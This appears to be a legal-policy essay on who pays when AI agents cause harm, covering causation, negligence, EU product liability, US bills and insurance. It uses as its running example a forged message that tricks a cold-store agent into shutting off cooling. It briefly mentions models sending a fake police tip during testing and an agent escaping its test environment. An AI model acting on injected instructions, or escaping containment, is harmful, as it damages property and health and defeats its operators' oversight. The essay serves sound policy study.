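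The last row also shows a gap in the but-for test. If the shutdown would have gone ahead unless all three agents objected, no single objection would have saved the medicines, and each company could say that its agent made no difference. Courts avoid that result when each of several acts would have been enough by itself. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, courts treat both as causes. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general rule, the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with the definition of cause that underlies the 1/(k+1) formula.

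The formula differs from comparative fault mainly because it doesn't measure carelessness. Suppose any one of the three agents could have stopped the shutdown by objecting. Two of the companies had tested their agents well, and the third had turned off its agent's sensor check to save money. All three agents score 1, but a jury could reasonably assign all the fault to the third company.

Chockler and Halpern's separate "degree of blame" comes closer to the law because it takes account of what a person knew. It is the person's responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible. If one rifle in a ten-man firing squad holds a live bullet and none of the men knows which, the man who fires it has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer might instead base the average on what the person should have known,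 which is how negligence law usually works.

Even this measure leaves out things a jury would consider. Suppose the store should have known that one stock report in 50 was wrong, and a wrong report was certain to spoil the goods inside. The store's degree of blame for acting on a report without checking is 0.02, whether it holds $100 of lettuce or $100,000 of medicines. Under Hand's formula, a $500 check would be worth paying for only in the second case. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, so malice alone would not give the saboteur a higher degree of blame than a careless engineer.

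The scores are most useful for showing how a system was built. If every agent scores 1, any one of them could have prevented the loss, and each company will find it hard to argue that its own agent's approval was irrelevant. But experts could still disagree about the model of events used to calculate the scores.

### Inferring fault from the accident

Courts dealt with missing evidence long before AI. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by who could not say why it fell. An English court held that the fall itself was evidence of carelessness. American courts allow the same inference under *res ipsa loquitur*.

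That helps the customer against the cold store, but spoiled medicines do not show which of several companies was careless. The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which doctor or nurse had hurt him. The court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what they had done, because he had been unconscious while they treated him.

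A customer could argue that companies whose agents jointly run a store are like the defendants in *Ybarra*. But many courts have limited *Ybarra* to defendants who shared responsibility for a patient, and it would be a poor fit for strangers whose agents met once online. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would make it easier to infer carelessness from an AI system's behaviour, but the claimant would still have to show which system malfunctioned.

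### When either of two companies may have done it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not fired the shot, a rule known as alternative liability. One of them had certainly injured the man, but the chance that it was any particular one was only 50%, so without this rule he would have recovered nothing.

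The rule could help where two maintenance firms' agents use the same login. Suppose a single command cut the cooling, the log shows only the login, and both firms had carelessly let their agents issue such commands without confirmation. Each firm would then have to prove that its own agent did not issue the command.

However, alternative liability normally requires the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused the harm and show that each of them was careless. If a hacker might have stolen the login, the customer may be unable to sue one of the possible culprits. The rule also does not apply to a chain of ten companies whose agents each have a reasonable 1% error rate, because the customer cannot show that they were all careless.

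Nobody needs to prove which company caused the harm if both certainly contributed, as when the logistics firm carelessly sent a false report and the store carelessly acted on it.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses missing proof more directly. It protects people, not companies, so the owner of the medicines could not use it. Suppose, however, that the store sends out the spoiled medicines, and a patient who becomes ill sues the company that developed the cooling agent.

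Under Article 9, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence is a log of several thousand messages.

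Article 10 leaves the patient to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must presume some of these in certain cases:

- It presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
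- It presumes the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that what she cannot fully prove is at least likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

These rules help the patient much more than an American court's power to penalise lost records, but they have gaps when several companies are involved. Article 9 binds only the parties to the case, so if the crucial message is in the logistics firm's records, she may have to sue that firm too or rely on national rules. A developer may also be unable to rebut a presumption because another company holds the evidence it needs. If a company kept no logs, it would have none to disclose, and the patient would have to rely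 on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove.

### Logs and lists of agents

Better records would help both claimants and careful companies. Yao treats the log of a person's interaction with an agent as the main evidence in a case, and the standard of care he proposes for agents includes keeping logs good enough for a forensic investigation.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would encourage such records. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it in September 2026, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. These would cover checking what agents do, testing their reliability and keeping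 tamper-proof logs. Companies would also keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents. Gottheimer said the bill would help companies know "exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks.

An inventory would help a claimant connect an agent to a company, a step that researchers studying failure attribution take for granted. In a tamper-proof log, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that if anyone later alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This protects the customer from a company that edits its records after the loss, and an honest company from being accused of doing so. It does not show that the company recorded everything. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the standards should cover what each agent received as well as what it did.

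The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Axios reported that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session. Even voluntary standards could affect lawsuits, because jurors may treat a published standard as evidence of what a reasonable company does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. An agent that runs a refrigerated store would probably not be classed as high-risk.

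Complete logs may contain medical details or trade secrets, which hackers could steal. Logs also give claimants evidence, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to keep fewer of them.

Ordinary negligence law does little to correct that incentive. The customer could argue that the store was careless not to keep logs, but the claim would fail for lack of a factual cause, because the medicines would have spoiled even with logs unless someone had read them in time to turn the cooling back on. A logging duty therefore helps injured people only if a missing log has a legal consequence of its own, such as a presumption against the company that should have kept it.

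## Which liability rules suit harms with several wrongdoers?

A company that keeps no logs benefits most from a rule that makes the victim prove carelessness. Lawmakers can choose rules that require less proof. They can also decide whether a company must pay for harm that someone else's wrong helped cause, and that choice strongly affects whether companies take precautions.

### How a share of the loss affects precautions

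Suppose a forged message has a 10% chance of spoiling the cold store's $100,000 of medicines in any year. For $6,000 a year, the deployer could buy software that blocks every shutdown until a person confirms it, which would cut the chance to 2%. The software would prevent an expected loss of $8,000 a year, more than its price, so under Hand's formula a deployer that goes without it is careless.

A deployer that looks only at its own costs may still skip the $6,000 software. If it pays 25% of the loss, it expects to lose only $2,500 a year. If it may have to pay 95%, because the saboteur has vanished and the customer can collect everything from one company, it expects to lose $9,500 and buys the software. The software saves the deployer money only if it would otherwise pay more than 60% of the loss.

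Strict liability does not change the deployer's choice. If the deployer buys the software and the medicines still spoil, it owes nothing in negligence because it took reasonable care, but under strict liability it would pay in the 2% of years when this happens.

| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, deployer pays 25% | $2,500 | $6,000 | Skip it |
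| Negligence, deployer pays 95% | $9,500 | $6,000 | Buy it |
| Strict liability, deployer pays 25% | $2,500 | $6,500 | Skip it |
| Strict liability, deployer pays 95% | $9,500 | $7,900 | Buy it |

In this example, the size of the deployer's share matters more than whether the customer must prove carelessness. Several liability is weakest against crime, because when a jury rightly puts most of the fault on the saboteur, the deployer has less reason to stop him. Section 14 of the apportionment Restatement avoids this problem by making the deployer liable for the saboteur's 60% as well as its own 25%, which gives it an expected loss of $8,500.

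The arithmetic assumes that every victim sues and wins. If only half do, even the deployer that faces a 95% share expects to lose $4,750, so it skips the precaution. But a store that ruins its customers' goods also loses customers, whatever the courts decide.

### Negligence and the case for existing law

In most American states, a company whose AI system caused harm after someone else's wrong pays only if it was careless, and then often only its own share of the damages. The Trump administration would largely keep this system. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent told Congress in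 September that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety.

A good argument for this position is that a developer knows its system better than a regulator does, so the threat of damages lets it choose the cheapest effective precautions. Courts can also judge each accident on its facts, without a list of forbidden designs that would soon be out of date. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, praised the common law's flexibility at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) similarly challenges the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive to liability law.

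But the argument works only if existing law makes AI companies liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether the companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent acts by itself. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally responsible.

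On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also warned developers to report incidents at once and repair the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The warning may make companies more careful, but it gives an injured person no claim for damages.

Other federal policy would narrow liability. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not answer for third parties' misuse of their tools. If Congress enacted that principle, the liability Bessent relies on would not exist in many cases with several wrongdoers. A court would also have to decide whether a saboteur who deceives an agent from outside is "misusing" it.

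### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

Some lawmakers would keep negligence as the standard but write the parties' duties into a statute. The Trump America AI Act, a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

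Colorado's 2026 law on discrimination by automated systems already divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault. Suppose a lender buys a scoring system that unlawfully rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, and she loses $50,000. If the developer trained the system on biased data and the lender ignored complaints, a jury might find the developer 70 percent at fault and the lender 30 percent. The developer would then owe $35,000 and the lender $15,000.

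This rule suits a dispute between two companies that are solvent and can be found. It also gives the lender a reason to act on complaints, since the lender cannot pass all the blame to its supplier. But if the developer goes bankrupt, the applicant would probably lose the $35,000, because Colorado generally makes each defendant pay only its own share.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some other states have proposed making developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow risk-management practices such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), on AI agents, treats liability as a penalty and immunity as an incentive, and calls for research on combining them.

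When several companies are at fault, giving one of them immunity shifts its share of the damages to the victim or the other companies. If the developer is immune, the customer in a several-liability state cannot recover the developer's 10% share. If the other defendants must cover that share, the deployer pays for the developer's carelessness and cannot get that money back from the developer. A narrower protection would let a company cite its compliance as evidence of care, and a jury could weigh that evidence against what went wrong.

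### Making hacking by agents a company's problem

The Hawley–Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with hacking. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026 in a release that Targeted News Service carried. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language report, sets out the terms. The bill would amend the federal hacking statute and create criminal and civil liability in two situations:

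- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it.

The developer's rule closely resembles negligence. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI ran models without their usual filters, the rule would let Hugging Face argue that OpenAI should have known what the models could do. Hugging Face would not need to prove that any person intended the intrusion. The hacking statute already allows some claims for the cost of investigating an attack, so a claim under it might avoid the economic-loss rule that blocks many negligence suits.

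If a user orders an agent to hack a bank, the user's crime would not free the developer from liability for failing to take reasonable measures, because Congress would be imposing a duty to guard against that kind of crime. Landlords have a similar duty to guard against intruders. A developer that took reasonable measures would not be liable, even if a skilled criminal got around them.

The strongest objection is that a developer who "should have known" may only have been careless, and criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for a prison sentence. Murphy has said that executives should face possible jail time. Congress could keep the civil claim for carelessness and reserve prosecution for knowing or reckless conduct.

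At the start of October, it was unclear whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to do so. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

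### Product liability in the European Union

European lawmakers have chosen product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

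Under Article 12 of the directive, an injured person may collect the whole loss from any company liable under it. Under Article 13, courts may not reduce or refuse compensation because a third party's act or omission also caused the damage, but they may do so if the victim was at fault.

Suppose a diabetic woman keeps her insulin in a home refrigerator that an AI agent controls. A saboteur's forged message leads the agent to switch the refrigerator off, and she injects spoiled insulin and needs hospital treatment. Her losses total €100,000. If the agent was defective, its developer owes her the full amount, although the saboteur was far more to blame. An American jury might assign the developer 10% of the fault, and in a several-liability state she would then collect a tenth of her loss from the developer.

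The preamble published by the Council of the EU specifically mentions third parties who exploit a security flaw. If the flaw makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the attacker's conduct does not reduce the company's liability. Companies therefore cannot argue that a third party's act was a superseding cause once a defect has helped cause the harm. The victim's carelessness may reduce liability, for example if she failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

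The developer can still argue that the agent was not defective. Nobody can build a language model that outsiders can never deceive, so perhaps people are not entitled to expect one. That argument is weaker when a cheap design, such as separate software that checks each shutdown, would have prevented the harm even if the model was just as easy to fool.

Another defence, in Article 11, frees a company from liability if it proves that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is unlikely to help developers with prompt injection, a weakness that has been public since 2022. It does not cover a flaw that the developer knows about but cannot remove.

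A software developer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update it supplied or a safety update it failed to supply while it had control. The preamble makes an exception if the owner did not install an update.

### Who can use the European rules

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data that they do not use for work. An insurer that has paid an injured person may take over that person's claim.

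These limits exclude many of the losses that AI agents cause. Heyneman's sponsorship deal, the ransom paid to the voice-cloning fraudster and the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance all involve money but no injury or property damage. Victims of such losses must rely on contract, national tort law or other rules, which the directive leaves in place.

The directive also says little about deployers. It makes manufacturers liable, along with makers of defective components and, in some cases, importers, distributors and online platforms. A business that uses an agent is not on that list, but it counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A cold store that switched off one setting would probably not meet that test, but one that retrained the agent for a new purpose might.

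A careless deployer's omission therefore counts as the act of a third party, and the developer pays the victim in full. Whether the developer can recover some of the money from the deployer depends on national law. The directive does allow a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that company. Such an agreement does not affect the victim, since Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit her claim.

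This arrangement helps injured people because they need to find only one solvent company and do not lose out if a criminal disappears. It also gives the developer a reason to design a safer system. The main objection is that the developer may pay for a deployer's poor decisions, and the deployer may take too little care if national law imposes little liability on it. Negligence claims against deployers are therefore also needed.

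The rules will differ between countries at first. By September 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted them into national law and twelve more countries had drafts (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

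The delay matters because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a country adopts it. An Austrian court could interpret its existing law in light of the directive, and an injured person might sue the state for its delay, but neither is as good as a direct claim. National versions also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, and that Finland and Sweden propose to make presumptions easier for claimants to rely on when proof is difficult.

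### The AI LEAD Act and the missing deployer

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to create federal product liability for AI systems. Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and should have the same right against the maker of an AI system (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

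The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way. The definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not easily deny responsibility for what its system learned to do.

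The European directive has a general rule on third parties' wrongs, but the bill does not. Claimants would still have to prove proximate cause, so the developer of the cooling agent could argue that the saboteur's crime was a superseding cause. That argument would probably fail, because the bill covers foreseeable misuse and prompt injection is well known. The bill does not mention comparative fault, so the amount the developer then paid might depend on the court's approach to it.

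The bill's definition of harm is much wider than Europe's and includes financial and reputational injury. The buyer defrauded by a sales agent could therefore have a claim that ordinary negligence law denies him. But the bill lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as those who may sue. It does not list companies, such as one that owned the spoiled medicines, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

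A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and the misuse proximately caused the harm. Leaving out a confirmation step normally doesn't count as either. If the deployer did neither, and the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case on request. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed, and may then seek reimbursement.

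The stand-in rule works well when the developer is foreign or bankrupt, because the victim always has someone to sue. But it gives the deployer almost no reason to be careful while the developer is solvent. Under this bill alone, the cold store's expected loss from skipping the $6,000 precaution would be close to zero. State negligence law could give deployers a reason to be careful, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. But a deployer might argue that a state claim conflicts with its right to dismissal.

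The bill is also unclear about joint fault. When a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, it makes each jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint liability ordinarily means liability for the whole of an indivisible loss, so a court would have to decide what "portion" means when a single shutdown caused the whole loss. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, leaves out the words limiting liability to a portion.

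The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee when it was introduced. It had not become law by August 2026, when Axios described the Take It Down Act, on nonconsensual intimate images, as the main federal AI-specific law so far. MultiState reports similar bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would treat unreasonably dangerous AI systems as defective products.

Courts may apply product liability to AI systems without new legislation, as the *Garcia* ruling suggests. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* warns that systems that keep changing after release complicate the idea of a fixed design. The EU directive deals with this by having courts consider a product's ability to learn and the manufacturer's continuing control.

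### Strict liability for developers

Product liability still requires a defect. A broader form of strict liability would make developers pay for harm their systems cause even if the claimant found nothing wrong with the design. American law already treats a few activities this way, such as blasting and storing explosives. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that under strict liability, injured people don't have to prove specific careless acts.

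In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for an explosives store strictly liable after thieves blew it up to hide their theft, damaging buildings for miles around. The thieves' crime did not excuse the companies, because the danger of an explosion was the reason storing explosives carried strict liability. If courts treated powerful AI models the same way, criminal misuse would often be one of the dangers that justified strict liability.

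Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm by their AI agents even if the developers took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Discussion drafts are released for comment and are not yet bills before Congress.

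The second is a model bill for legislators to adopt, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would impose strict liability only for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over 12 months, as well as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only powerful general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

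Every frontier developer in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves according to their causal contributions. They could not use the model's autonomy as a defence, which California already forbids. For five years after release, a developer that publishes its model's weights would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that later versions cause. If a criminal stripped the refusals from an open model and used it to spread a disease that killed 200 people, the criminal's act would not free the original developer from liability, provided such use was foreseeable.

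The model bill exempts deployers and users, and cancels contracts that would make them reimburse the developer. Small companies cannot test or repair the models they buy, as the Institute argues, but a hospital or power company does decide what equipment to connect to the model. The bill leaves existing negligence claims in place, so deployers would still have some reason to limit the agent's powers.

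The thresholds create a sharp cut-off. Families must prove carelessness or a defect if 99 people die and there is no other qualifying harm, but not if 100 die. A legislature may accept that to keep ordinary accidents outside the rule. The cold store's $100,000 loss would count towards the billion-dollar total only if the same model caused enough similar losses within a year.

According to LaCasse, Ohm urged strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. Because this rule depends on the type of injury, it would help one badly injured patient as much as the victims of a catastrophe, but people who lost only money would have to rely on other rules.

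### Weil against Ramakrishnan

The main argument for strict liability, which Weil made in a 2024 article on catastrophic risk, is that courts cannot tell which precautions a developer should have taken. A jury can see that a missing confirmation step was careless, but it can hardly decide whether a developer should have trained a model for another month, chosen a different training method or not built it at all. Strict liability makes the developer weigh those choices, because the developer pays for the harm whichever one it makes.

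Weil also worries about harms too large for anyone to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected harm of $1 billion. If the company could pay at most $100 billion, its expected cost is only $10 million, and ordinary damages give it no reason to consider the other $990 million.

Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If the company could expect 100 such cases, each would need an extra $9.9 million in damages to make up the difference. An agent that broke out of its test environment and did $100,000 of damage might then cost its developer $10 million, because the incident came close to something much worse.

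This proposal would change American law considerably. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 99 times those damages. Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ widely.

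Ramakrishnan defends a negligence rule because useful models benefit people who do not pay for them. A company that sells a model to a laboratory earns a fee, while patients may benefit from the laboratory's discoveries. If the company had to pay for all the harm while earning only part of the benefit, it might hold back a model that would do far more good than harm.

Suppose a model produces $100 million of benefits, but customers pay only $30 million for it. It costs $20 million to build and does $15 million of harm despite reasonable care. Releasing it leaves society $65 million better off. Under strict liability, the company would lose $5 million, so it does not release the model. Under negligence, it is not liable for the harm, so it releases the model and makes $10 million.

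But suppose the harm is $90 million. Society is $10 million worse off, yet the careful company still makes $10 million under a negligence rule, so it releases the model. In theory a court could find the release itself careless, but courts seldom judge whether a company should have engaged in an activity at all. The dispute therefore depends partly on how the benefits of advanced models that companies aren't paid for compare with the harm that remains after reasonable precautions, and nobody has measured this well.

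A supporter of strict liability can also reply that governments could use research grants or prizes to reward developers directly for benefits they are not paid for. Exempting developers from liability is a poor substitute, because the exemption is worth most to the company whose model does the most harm. Ramakrishnan's side can answer that a liability rule has to work in the world as it is, where governments do not pay developers for most of these benefits.

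Because any liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is inadequate by itself and "in certain respects perverse", and favours strong regulation in advance. Strict liability may reduce part of this problem. In a negligence suit, the victim can use an internal report that predicted the accident as evidence of carelessness, but under strict liability the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The company would still have a reason to hide the accident itself.

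Ramakrishnan's proposals would widen developers' duties and make carelessness easier to prove, so both scholars would give the victim of a fraudulent sales agent a claim that current law denies. They disagree most about developers that took all reasonable care and still caused harm.

### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability would make the deployer pay for its AI agent's "wrongs" as it pays for an employee's. Scholars such as Lior support the idea, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects it for English law.

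The best argument for this rule is that it would treat stores that use agents the same as stores that employ engineers. If the agent did something that would have been careless for an engineer to do, the customer would not have to search the store's records for a manager's careless decision.

The rule's main weakness appears when someone else has already done wrong. If the saboteur's message would have fooled a careful engineer, the agent did no wrong by obeying it, so the company is not vicariously liable. The customer would again have to show that the company was careless to give the agent so much power. The careful-engineer test is also a poor fit for a machine that reads thousands of messages without getting tired and can fall for tricks that no person would.

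Vicarious liability may also fail to change the deployer's behaviour. If a jury would have given a careless engineer 30% of the fault, on top of the deployer's own 25%, the deployer owes 55%. It then expects to lose $5,500 a year, so it still saves money by skipping the $6,000 precaution. Vicarious liability would work better if the deployer also had to cover the missing saboteur's share, but that second rule would then provide most of the incentive.

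### When the liable company cannot pay

Even full liability has little effect on a company with few assets. If the cold store's operator has only $50,000 in assets, it can lose no more than that, whatever the court awards. Its expected loss is $5,000, so it skips the $6,000 precaution under every rule in the table. Making a large developer jointly liable would protect the customer but would not make the operator more careful.

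The law can make someone else liable in place of an insolvent company, as the AI LEAD Act does with deployers. The EU directive also lets countries use or create compensation schemes for victims when no liable company can pay them, preferably without public money. Such a scheme helps victims, but it improves safety only if careless companies contribute more than careful ones.

Liability insurance can compensate victims and still encourage precautions if the insurer checks what the operator does. Under strict liability with a 95% share, a fair yearly premium, before the insurer's costs, would be $9,500 without the confirmation software and $1,900 with it. The $7,600 discount is more than the software's price, so the operator buys it, even if its own assets are small. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the operator has no financial reason to buy the software. Small companies may also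 go uninsured unless the law or their customers require insurance.

AI is harder to insure than fires or car crashes because insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, and a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. An operator may therefore have no cover for the event that worries its customers.

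Weil has proposed making insurance compulsory for developers of advanced AI. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund if an accident exceeds that cover. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety practices. But the comparison is limited, because there are few reactors and the government licenses each one, whereas anyone can copy a published AI model and run it anywhere.
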